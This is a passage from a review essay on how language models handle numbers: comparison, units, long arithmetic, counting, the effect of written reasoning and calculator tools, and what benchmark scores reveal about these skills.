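This raised average accuracy by 3.22 points, from 91.61% to 94.83%. The comparison is with models that had already had ordinary training, although the paper's abstract calls them "base models". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved by 11 points, while Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. The average gain suggests that clearer internal information helps, but the added term also gives the model a second training signal from the same correct answers, which could itself raise accuracy.

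The study supports an internal explanation of the 9.11 error only by analogy, because its models failed on mixed notation, while 9.9 and 9.11 are both written as decimals.

### Distance and ratio effects

Psychologists have found that people pick the larger of two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart, which is called the distance effect. For example, comparing 1 and 9 takes less time than comparing 1 and 2. At the same distance, smaller numbers are easier, so comparing 1 and 2 takes less time than comparing 8 and 9. The ratio effect covers both cases, as people are faster when the ratio between the numbers is larger. A common explanation is that people place numbers on a mental line where larger numbers lie closer together, as on a logarithmic scale.

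Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for these effects in six models from the time of BERT and GPT-2, using the numbers 1 to 9. They measured how similar the models' internal representations of two numbers were, rather than asking the models to compare them, and assumed that numbers with similar representations would be harder to tell apart. On average, distance explained 95% of the variation in similarity and ratio explained 79%. The figure for distance is inflated because Shah and colleagues first averaged all pairs at the same distance, which left only eight points to fit.

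In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), when GPT-3 compared the sizes of animals, its confidence in its answers grew with the difference in size. When it compared plain numbers, its confidence in the right answer was too high for any such effect to show.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and those from Shah and colleagues do not show whether a model compares numbers correctly. Cacioli examined both representations and answers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In every layer of the upper half of both networks, the spacing of the representations of numbers, durations and distances was closer to logarithmic than to linear. But on questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is more, only Llama's answers showed a threshold for telling two quantities apart, a difference of about 20%, which is within the human range. Both models did no better than chance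 on durations and distances.

Cacioli also shifted the internal states along the direction that encodes size. This affected the answers about four times as much as a random shift in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, but only 1.2 times as much in later layers, where the pattern was clearest. The layers where a classifier reads a number's size most easily may therefore not be the ones that determine the answer. This caution applies to Yuchi and colleagues' classifiers, which were most accurate in the higher layers. Across their seven models, though, classifier accuracy in the first three layers was a good predictor of how well a model answered.

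If a model compared numbers by their approximate size, 121 and 721 should be much easier to compare than 121 and 127. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed, so it did worst on the pairs that were furthest apart. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that the model represents numbers digit by digit. Tokenization can't explain the errors, because the model reads each of these numbers as a single token. The perfect scores Yuchi and colleagues report for same-notation pairs therefore don't extend to every model and prompt.

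### Quantities with units

To decide whether 4 cm is longer than 35 mm, a model has to take both the numbers and the units into account. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, express such a comparison as a margin:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r is the number and s is the size of its unit. If the metre is 1, s is 0.01 for a centimetre and 0.001 for a millimetre. The logarithms are base 10. The first quantity is larger than the second if the margin is positive and smaller if it is negative.

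| Pair | Difference in numbers | Difference in units | Margin | Larger quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm and 35 mm | +0.06 | +1 | +1.06 | 40 cm |
| 4 cm and 35 mm | −0.94 | +1 | +0.06 | 4 cm |
| 4 cm and 45 mm | −1.05 | +1 | −0.05 | 45 mm |

The first pair is easy because 40 is larger than 35 and a centimetre is larger than a millimetre. In the other two pairs, the millimetres have the larger number and the centimetres the larger unit. A model that used only which number and which unit was larger would treat these two pairs alike and get one of them wrong.

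Sasaki and colleagues had seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, compare pairs of lengths or masses and answer directly. The models did well when the margin between the two values was large, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the margin approached zero. They also tended to do worse when a pair mixed metric and imperial units.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity to the other. They gave their predictor different kinds of information and measured how much of the variation in preference it explained. The table shows some results for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths. In a close pair, one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

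| Information given to the predictor | Variation explained, all pairs (%) | Variation explained, close pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 69.0 | 2.2 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 69.2 | 3.5 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7 | 76.3 |

On close pairs, the margin between the two lengths predicted almost none of the variation in the model's preferences, while two crude cues predicted most of it. The margin would have predicted those preferences well if the model reliably converted both lengths to the same unit before comparing them. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model combines separate rules of thumb about numbers and units.

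They then tested this by replacing parts of the model's internal state with parts from other questions. Replacing the parts that encoded the differences in numbers and units changed the answer as predicted more reliably than replacing those that encoded each length on a common scale. But replacing the common-scale parts also had an effect, so the model seems to do some conversion.

The study compared a limited set of explanations, and others might fit better. It also covered only short, direct answers, whereas a model that writes out its steps can convert 4 cm to 40 mm and then compare 40 with 35.

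### Where errors remain

Leading models now rarely fail at plain comparison. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models in late 2025 and found that almost all made no errors in finding a minimum or maximum or sorting a list. The documented weaknesses are narrower, involving mixed notation, different units and close values, and are most severe when small models answer directly.

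Larger models can also make the old decimal mistake when they don't reason first. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gave several versions of GPT-5 the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11. The chat version, which does not reason before answering, was right in 4 of 50 attempts, while the versions with minimal reasoning were right in 47 to 50 of 50. As with Llama 3.1 8B, layout affected accuracy. Putting the prompt on one line instead of three raised the chat version's accuracy from about 10% to about 45%.

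The United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar error. GPT-5 in Microsoft 365 solved 10.9 = x + 10.11 and got −0.21 instead of 0.79. One way to get this answer is to assume that 10.11 is larger, subtract 10.9 from it column by column, forget to take the borrowed 1 from the whole part, and add a minus sign. The subtraction error may therefore have started with misjudging which number was larger. A user in the forum thread reported that the chat version got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. The added zero doesn't change the value, but even someone who reads the decimals as whole numbers would then order them correctly, because 90 is greater than 11.

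## Arithmetic, number formats and counting, with and without written steps

The subtraction 5.9 − 5.11 involves only short decimals. To test a wider range of numbers, Yang and colleagues based the *Number Cookbook* test on what pupils learn in primary and secondary school. It uses four formats: whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation (such as 5.7 × 10²). Its 17 tasks fall into four groups.

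| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 | Add 8/7 and 3/5 (61/35) |
| Comparison | 2 | Find the larger of 9.9 and 9.11 (9.9) |
| Digits | 6 | Add 12345 and 34567 without carrying (46802) |
| Conversion | 3 | Write 3/4 as a decimal (0.75) |

The test covers 41 of the 68 possible combinations of four formats and 17 tasks, leaving out those that make no sense, are too complex or duplicate another task. Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 questions for each combination and each length. The longest numbers have 20 digits in the harder tasks and 100 in the easier ones. The models had to answer directly.

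Besides exact match, Yang and colleagues report a more lenient score called digit match, the share of the correct answer's digits that the model got right. They line up the two numbers at the decimal point and compare them digit by digit. In their example, with stars here under the matching digits, the comparison looks like this:

```
correct   31415.92653582
answer      425.925535321
            * * ** *** *
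```

Eight of the 13 digits match, so digit match is 0.62, while exact match is 0. Digit match helps distinguish one mistake from many, but it ignores the size of the error, which in this example makes the answer about 74 times too small.

These results are for models from 2024. GPT-4o became less accurate at adding whole numbers as the numbers got longer, falling from nearly 100% in the shortest of four length bands to about 80%, 40% and 15% in the next three. Its accuracy at adding decimals fell from 90% to less than 5%. Alibaba's Qwen2 could almost always state how many digits a short number had, but it was right less than 5% of the time in the two longest bands.

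On fractions and scientific notation, the better models averaged below 20% even with numbers of one to four digits. They may have been able to read the fractions but failed at the arithmetic. Adding 8/7 and 3/5 requires finding the common denominator, 35, converting the fractions to 40/35 and 21/35, and then adding them. A model that answers directly has to do all this before it writes the first digit.

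*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) shows the effect of format alone more clearly, because it writes the same quantity in several ways. In three sets of results, scientific notation lowered accuracy from almost 100% to between 14.5% and 34.7%. Percentages and number words changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Long numbers also cause errors that have little to do with the skill being tested. When models had to pick the larger of two very long decimals, about 60% of the digits in their answers matched the correct answer, but the answers were 30 to 60 digits too long or too short. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was writing a number of the right length. A model could have picked the right number and copied it badly.

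Extra training on the tasks improved a Llama model's performance on many of them, though not all, so a lack of such training explains part of the weakness. Changing the tokens, the position encoding or how numbers were written during this extra training did not help.

### How long additions go wrong

Bie and colleagues tested only the addition of two whole numbers, but they examined the errors closely. They gave every model 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told it to write only the answer. They marked generously, counting a reply with two different totals as correct if either was right.

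Many of the errors fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one number had shifted sideways:

```
correct        shifted by one place
  555555         5555550
+ 123456       +  123456
--------       ---------
  679011         5679006
```

Bie and colleagues count a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers being added by up to ten places. A random answer would meet this criterion about 0.002% of the time.

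A close-carry error is a mistake in carrying when a column adds up to 9 or 10, just below or at the point where carrying begins. In 10 + 19, the right-hand column adds up to 9, so nothing is carried and the answer is 29. A model that carries anyway might write 39. In 11 + 19, the column adds up to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes 20 instead of 30.

Carrying is hard for a model that answers without written steps because it writes the leftmost digit before working through the columns that determine whether a 1 is carried into it. For example, 152 + 247 is 399, but 152 + 249 is 401, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer.

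| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | More common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

These percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers, not error rates. A close-carry error usually leaves most of the digits right, but a misalignment can spoil the whole answer and make it ten times too large.

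#### A formula for carrying errors

Bie and colleagues describe close-carry errors with a simple formula. If a sum has n close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a correct answer = (1 − p)^n

About a fifth of columns produce a close carry. One can check this by listing the 100 possible pairs of digits. Ten pairs add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, which makes 19%. If a 1 arrives from the column to the right, the pairs that matter are those that add up to 8 or 9, and there are again 19 of them. A small error rate per carry therefore becomes a large one for long numbers:

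| Digits in each number | Close carries, on average | Correct if p = 1% | Correct if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% | 36% |

To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carrying error. The pattern was often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, so their errors were not fully independent. The formula also leaves out misalignment, which was the bigger problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

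#### Tokens and misalignment

Tokenization seems to cause some of the misalignment. GPT-5 splits numbers into three-digit tokens, so a 99-digit number divides evenly, while a 100-digit number leaves a single digit at the end. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was divisible by three. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned a sum, the most common shift was three places, the length of a full token.

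Splitting numbers into single digits would not solve the problem, though, because the models that do this tended to make more misalignment errors overall, usually by one place.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they reply, so their results don't necessarily show how well they add without any steps.

### The smallest product a model gets wrong

A model with a high average score can still fail on a small calculation. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) therefore looks for the point up to which a model makes no errors. When told to answer with only the integer, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but it gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. One way to get this answer is to add 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254 but forget to carry the 1 into the hundreds.

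Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller one made no errors up to 33 and the larger one made none up to 42. This limit depends on the wording of the question. For the 14-billion-parameter version, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts. The limit is therefore more useful for warning that a model may make errors with larger numbers than for guaranteeing that it makes none with smaller ones.

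### Counting

Sato also asked GPT-5.2 whether the string 11000 has an odd or an even number of 1s, and it answered odd, although the string has two. Counting is a useful test of numeracy because it requires no knowledge of arithmetic methods, and it comes up whenever a user asks how many rows in a table meet some condition. NumericBench's string test also required counting, but a model first had to pick out the numbers from the letters.

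In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list that repeated the word "apple" ten times and asked how many times the word appeared.

| Model | Answer with spaces between the words | Answer with commas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 |
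| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 10 |

A simple classifier could recover the count from the internal states with high accuracy, even in the models that answered incorrectly. Yuchi and colleagues found the same kind of gap between internal states and answers in comparisons, but Venkatesh also switched off the block near the end of the network where the wrong number appeared, which changed the answer. In these models, at least, the errors come mainly from a failure to carry the count into the answer.

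Models can also miscount lists of different words. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models on lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time with 10 items but only 5% of the time with 11. It often gave a nearby even number when the correct count was odd, while Llama 3.1 70B tended to undercount.

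Token splitting can't easily explain these errors. Random strings take about four times as many tokens per item as common words, but all seven models counted the strings more accurately. The strings may have been easier to tell apart, which would offset any harm from the extra tokens.

#### How far leading models can count

These models are small or old. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models, including recent ones, on long rows of identical items such as "a, a, a". It defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which the model gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317.

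The models' accuracy dropped abruptly as length increased, generally from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, made only a few isolated errors at lengths up to 317, then failed within a narrow range.

A model's counting capacity also depends on the symbol and separator used in the list. One leading model counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the items, but only up to 19 with section signs (§). Dai and Fan tested 11 combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Differences between models explained 77% of the variation in capacity, and the combinations explained 6%. The ranking of the models therefore stays mostly the same across lists, but Claude Fable 5's capacity of 317 applies to one kind of list, not to counting in general.

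In 32 of its 47 errors just past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short. It seems to have lost a hundred while keeping a running total, rather than roughly guessing the length.

Dai and Fan drew a stronger conclusion in the first version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They argued that models count with a limited set of internal states, much as people count on their fingers, and that they lack general logical ability. The later version treats the link between counting and other long tasks as a hypothesis, which fits the evidence better. A failure to count 700 identical letters shows a limit on one unusual task, and models with a low counting capacity may still do other long tasks well.

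### What written steps change

Anyone adding two 50-digit numbers would write down the steps. A test that forbids written steps may reveal a weakness that rarely matters in practice, because a reasoning model can work through the sum before it answers. Newer test results support this objection for arithmetic, but not for every number skill.

The late-2025 evaluation by Kreitner and colleagues, in which leading models made almost no errors on comparison tasks, also covered calculation. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and the models were told not to use calculators. The models did very well on addition and averages even with little or no reasoning, which is compatible with the results of Bie and colleagues, whose sums had up to 100 digits.

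Multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations were much harder. To compare the errors, Kreitner and colleagues used a score that measures roughly what share of 15 significant digits is correct:

error = |answer − correct value| / (|answer| + |correct value|)

score = −log₁₀(error) / 15, with a maximum of 1

GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 has an error of 100/20,728, or about 0.005, which gives a score of about 0.15, equivalent to a little over two correct digits. Answering 425.93 instead of 31,415.93, which got 0.62 on digit match, would score almost zero on this measure because the answer is far too small.

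Without reasoning, no model scored above 60% on any of the four harder tasks. A score of 60% corresponds to an average of about nine correct digits. Nine correct digits would be more than enough for most household or business calculations, but the same average could come from a mixture of exact answers and answers wrong from the first digit.

With extensive reasoning, the models did much better, but they used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Kreitner and colleagues treat the commercial models' scores as upper limits because they could not see everything those models did, and some may have used a calculator anyway.

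#### Results from 2026

An informal test suggests that multiplication has improved since then. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) tested models on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

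The page contrasts this with May 2025, when no model solved the nine-digit product. However, the earlier run compared answers with a rounded value, because JavaScript can't store such a large product exactly. An exact answer would probably have been marked wrong. OpenAI's reasoning models had already solved the other six problems in 2025, so the best models may have improved less than it appears. The nine-digit factors are also runs of consecutive digits, and a model could have seen their product in training.

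In a larger and more careful test on 31 October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems with random numbers, 20 at each of 11 lengths. The models added numbers of 10 to 1,000 digits and multiplied numbers of 2 to 20 digits. Most models used a high or their highest reasoning setting, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The table shows how many answers six of the models got exactly right.

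| Model | Sums, 100 digits (of 20) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products, 20 digits (of 20) | All problems (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 156 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

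GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got all 120 products right. Their only errors were in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, far longer than anything in a price list or a lab report. With written steps, the best models of late 2026 can do ordinary whole-number arithmetic very reliably. The test did not include division, fractions or scientific notation, so it doesn't show whether the problems with number formats have also gone away.

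The few remaining errors from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are hard to notice because they came in finished answers that looked like correct ones, with between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors occurred because it ran out of tokens, which the user can at least notice. Running out of tokens was also the main problem for most of the openly available models, but not for Gemma 4 31B, which finished 46 of its 64 wrong answers.

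#### When written steps don't help

Written steps can make a weak model worse. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of Mohsenvand's 220 problems without reasoning and only 3 with it, because its reasoning used up the token limit on all the others.

Counting identical items is another exception. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero, although individual models gained or lost a lot. On a task that required tracking objects as they swapped places, reasoning increased the length models could handle by a median factor of 4.6.

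Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what a model can write down. After each swap, it can note where every object is, and the text shows which swap comes next. In a row of identical letters, a note such as "50 so far" doesn't help much because nothing in the text marks the fiftieth letter, as a person's pencil mark would. This should matter less for most real lists, since their items differ.

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, shows how to make written arithmetic fully reliable. A small model receives only three cells of a written sum at a time, such as two digits and a carry. It writes the resulting digit and the next carry, and an ordinary program then moves to the next column. The model handles all 2,446 possible inputs correctly, and Mohsenvand proved that this guarantees correct steps for numbers of any length, as long as the program supplies the right cells. No finite test can guarantee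 this when each step may also depend on earlier ones, as in ordinary written reasoning.

Sketchpad solved all 220 problems, but an ordinary program arranges the columns and controls the order of the steps, so the system works much like a calculator with a language model inside.

### What a calculator replaces

The simplest fix for weak arithmetic is to give the model a calculator or let it run code. In the addition test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly below 100% as the numbers grew. GPT-4o's 15% on long additions matters little in practice to someone whose chatbot reliably uses code.

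Yang and colleagues left tools out of their test partly because a tool call takes time, and partly because they consider number skills without tools necessary for general intelligence. The first reason is more convincing. The second is a weak argument that these skills are useful, since an accountant who uses a spreadsheet is no worse at the job. Kreitner and colleagues add that a model that leaves all its calculations to a tool can't use intermediate results in its internal processing. They call both tools and long reasoning "crutches" and propose writing each number as a single token instead. In their experiments, this let even small models learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

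A calculator helps only if the model calls it, finds the right numbers, enters the right expression and copies the result into its answer.

#### Deciding to use it

The code-running Gemini still made some errors in the addition test because it either did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Sato points out that a model may do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong, or avoid tool calls to save space during a long task.

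*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a test of the decision to call a tool for arithmetic. The problems use familiar operations and range from 20 + 20 through (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 to products of numbers in the billions. The decision is easy at the extremes but harder in the middle, where a model would have to predict where its own errors begin. GPT-5.2 got every product up to 126 × 126 right and then failed at 127 × 82, which doesn't look much harder.

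#### Turning words into a calculation

Mohsenvand also trained a version of Sketchpad's model to call the exact calculator during a conversation. On new phrasings, the new version called the calculator in 98.9% of the cases that needed it, compared with 80.9% for the original model with four examples in its prompt. But it wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems, so the result didn't answer the user's question even though the calculator's arithmetic was correct.

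On 1,069 GSM8K problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development, the trained model scored 49.1% with the calculator, while the original model scored 54.9% without it. The trained model did worse both when it called the calculator and when it answered directly, so the training probably weakened its reasoning, and the calculator's exact arithmetic did not make up for the loss.

A calculator also doesn't help with choosing the operations. In the game of 24, the player has to combine four numbers to make 24, as in (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. The arithmetic is trivial, but finding the right combination is difficult. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (Rahman, 2025) tested five chat assistants around New Year 2025. They scored between 74% and 95% on calculations and prime-number checks, but between 10% and 73% on this game.

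#### Skill by skill

Ni sorts number tasks into categories that include extraction, conversion, arithmetic, comparison and retrieval. A tool helps more with some of these than with others.

| Skill | What a calculator or code can do | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Give an exact or very precise result | Choose the operation and enter the right numbers |
| Comparing and sorting | Put any numbers in order | Use the same unit and recognise when 9.11 is a version number or a date |
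| Converting formats | Turn 3/4 into 0.75 | Understand what "half as many" or "5.7 million" refers to |
| Counting | Count a list of any length, with code | Pass on the complete list |
| Finding a number | Search a well-organised table, with code | Know which column and which row the question means |
| Judging size | Check a result against a stated limit | Notice that a result is implausible |

Arithmetic is the skill that a calculator replaces most completely. Comparison is next, since a program never ranks 9.11 above 9.9 once it has both as ordinary numbers. How much code helps with retrieval depends on where the data are. Code can find the first day on which a share price reached 61.76 yuan if the table is in a file, but if the table is only in the conversation, the model may first have to copy it into the program.

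Models can also make copying errors. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call without counting them. Both copied the row perfectly up to a few hundred items, then began to make errors. Beyond that point, code would have correctly counted a row that had been copied incorrectly.

A calculator is least useful for noticing mistakes made before or after the calculation. If a model miscopies 1,337,042 classes as 13,337,042, the calculator returns the exact income for about ten times too many classes. To catch the mistake, the model has to compare the result with the numbers in the question and see that it is far too large.

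## What a benchmark score says about number skills

Someone choosing a model for invoices or lab reports rarely has separate results for retrieval, comparison and arithmetic, and usually has to rely on a few well-known benchmark scores. The argument against these benchmarks depends on the claims that their scores predict number skills poorly (premise 2) and that people rely on them anyway (premise 3).

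Premise 2 is a question of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. A score can be valid for one claim and not for another. In their worked example, they judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths questions, but they want more clarity when people use the result to make claims about "logical reasoning". They also suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 48 + 48/2 for the scoring program to evaluate. That would make GSM8K a purer test of reasoning but remove most of its arithmetic.

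### How closely scores rise and fall together

The correlation r is the usual measure of whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. It is 1 when plotting one set of scores against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average r of 0.82. The correlation between GSM8K and BBH, a set of tasks that earlier models did poorly on, was 0.96.

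Other collections of scores show the same tendency. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews two older studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

These figures count against premise 2, but they may make the benchmarks look more informative than they are. Among children aged 4 to 12, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but height is a poor guide to which of two eight-year-olds knows more words. Krakauer similarly argues that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Release date doesn't fully explain the correlation, since it still averaged 0.90 among eight models released within about a year of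 each other in 2023 and 2024. Among the four newest models it was 0.43, but four models are too few to establish a decline.

A high correlation also doesn't show which ability a test measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same ability ranked the models more alike than tests of different abilities did. The knowledge tests and the reasoning tests often did not. A score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore reflect a model's general strength more than its reasoning. Such a score can still predict how well a model does arithmetic, but it can't show when a model that is strong overall is weak at one skill.

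In a subset of these benchmarks, whether two tests shared a scoring format predicted how well their results agreed about twice as strongly as whether they measured the same ability. Desai and colleagues also had to drop BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, because the best model scored above the median model by less than 5% of the scale.

All of these studies compare broad benchmarks with each other rather than with tests of single number skills.

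### Word problems taken apart

*PyraMathBench* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the same models on whole word problems and on the separate skills within them. Six annotators broke 7,404 word problems from six existing datasets into smaller questions. One question might ask for the bare calculation, and another for a unit conversion that the problem needs. There are 14 types of question, four of which use images. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the total as 27,215 questions, while the full paper gives 32,505.

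Numerical answers get partial credit. An exact answer scores 100, and the score falls to 0 as the error grows to 1%. A model that converts kilograms to pounds with 2.2 instead of 2.20462 is off by about 0.2% and scores 79. The 11 models could write out their steps, and the table shows scores for six of them.

| Model | Word problems | Arithmetic | Classifying numbers | Converting units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
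| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 81.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 96.0 | 83.8 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.8 | 95.1 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.1 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 82.5 | 95.1 | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 89.3 | 72.7 | 24.3 |

The top four models are within two points of each other on word problems, but their unit-conversion scores range from 36.6 to 82.7. A buyer who saw only the word-problem scores would have no reason to expect this. Qwen2.5-Math's score of 3.5 is less informative, because Ouyang and colleagues found that the models trained specially in mathematics often ignored instructions, for example by solving a problem when asked only to rewrite it as an expression.

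The word-problem score separates weak models from strong ones, but there is no good evidence that it can rank the strong ones by arithmetic. Across all 11 models, the correlation between word problems and arithmetic was 0.90, but most of that comes from the weakest models, so it is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it looks. LLaVA and Mistral 7B scored below 45 on word problems and below 70 on arithmetic, far behind the rest. Among the seven models that scored above 80 on word problems, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.25, and with so few models the true value could be anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive.

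The gap between a whole task and its parts is wider on the image questions. GPT-4o scored 73.0 on problems with a picture, 12.3 on picking out the numbers needed to solve them, and 1.9 on counting objects. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models solve many of these problems from the text and rarely use the picture. In one case they examined, GPT-4o could read the numbers in an image but listed the wrong ones. A high score on the whole problems is therefore poor evidence that a model can pick the right number from a chart.

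### The same models on three benchmarks

Ni tested three model families on *Number Cookbook*, NumericBench and *GSM-Symbolic*, running Gemini 3 with both minimal and high reasoning. The models ranked in a different order on each benchmark.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number Cookbook*, shorter numbers | 76.6 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
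| *Number Cookbook*, longer numbers | 40.2 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 85.0 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| *GSM-Symbolic*, main version | 96.8 | 75.7 | 26.4 | 78.2 |
| *GSM-Symbolic*, one added condition | 94.3 | 85.5 | 10.5 | 56.3 |

GPT-5.4 came last on *Number Cookbook* and first on the other two tests. Ni concludes that skill with bare numbers only partly predicts skill with numbers in a text. The pattern fits premise 2, but three model families are too few to show how closely the two skills are correlated. Two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six by chance.

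Some of the figures are also hard to believe. Gemini 3's 26.4% on *GSM-Symbolic* is well below the 41.4% that Apple's team reported for Phi-2, a small model from 2023. Claude scored almost 10 points higher on problems with an added condition that should make them harder. A program that looked for the final answer in the wrong place, or a limit on answer length, could produce such results. Ni doesn't report the number of problems or how answers were extracted, so readers can't rule out either cause.

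Answer format can change a ranking. Desai and colleagues compared their results for three models with those from HELM, an older evaluation project. The models ranked differently on four benchmarks that score free text by exact match. HELM had given the models solved examples that showed the expected format, while Desai and colleagues had given none. They attributed the change to formatting and excluded all four benchmarks. The ranking did not change on GSM8K, which they ran the same way.

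Ni's comparison of the two Gemini settings is more useful because it holds the model constant. On longer numbers, high reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%, but used 6,247 tokens per request instead of 293, about 21 times as many. Accuracy rose by 28.7 points on tasks that require a procedure, such as addition, and by 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting formats. On shorter numbers, high reasoning lowered the overall score by about 6 points, which Ni attributes to overthinking.

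Under the minimal setting, the model probably still wrote out some working. It used no hidden reasoning tokens, but its visible answers averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 for the same questions under high reasoning. The experiment therefore seems to compare short written steps with long hidden ones, and provides little evidence about a model that writes only the answer.

### Numbers in patient records

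A hospital might want to know when a patient's blood pressure first fell below a safe limit. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, built ClinicNumRobBench from the real vital signs of 200 patients, each with 1 to 50 records. It covers four skills:

- **Retrieval:** giving the heart rate at a stated time.
- **Arithmetic:** calculating, for example, mean arterial pressure, which is the lower blood-pressure reading plus a third of the difference between the two readings.
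- **Comparison:** giving the time of the highest temperature, or the first time a reading crossed a limit.
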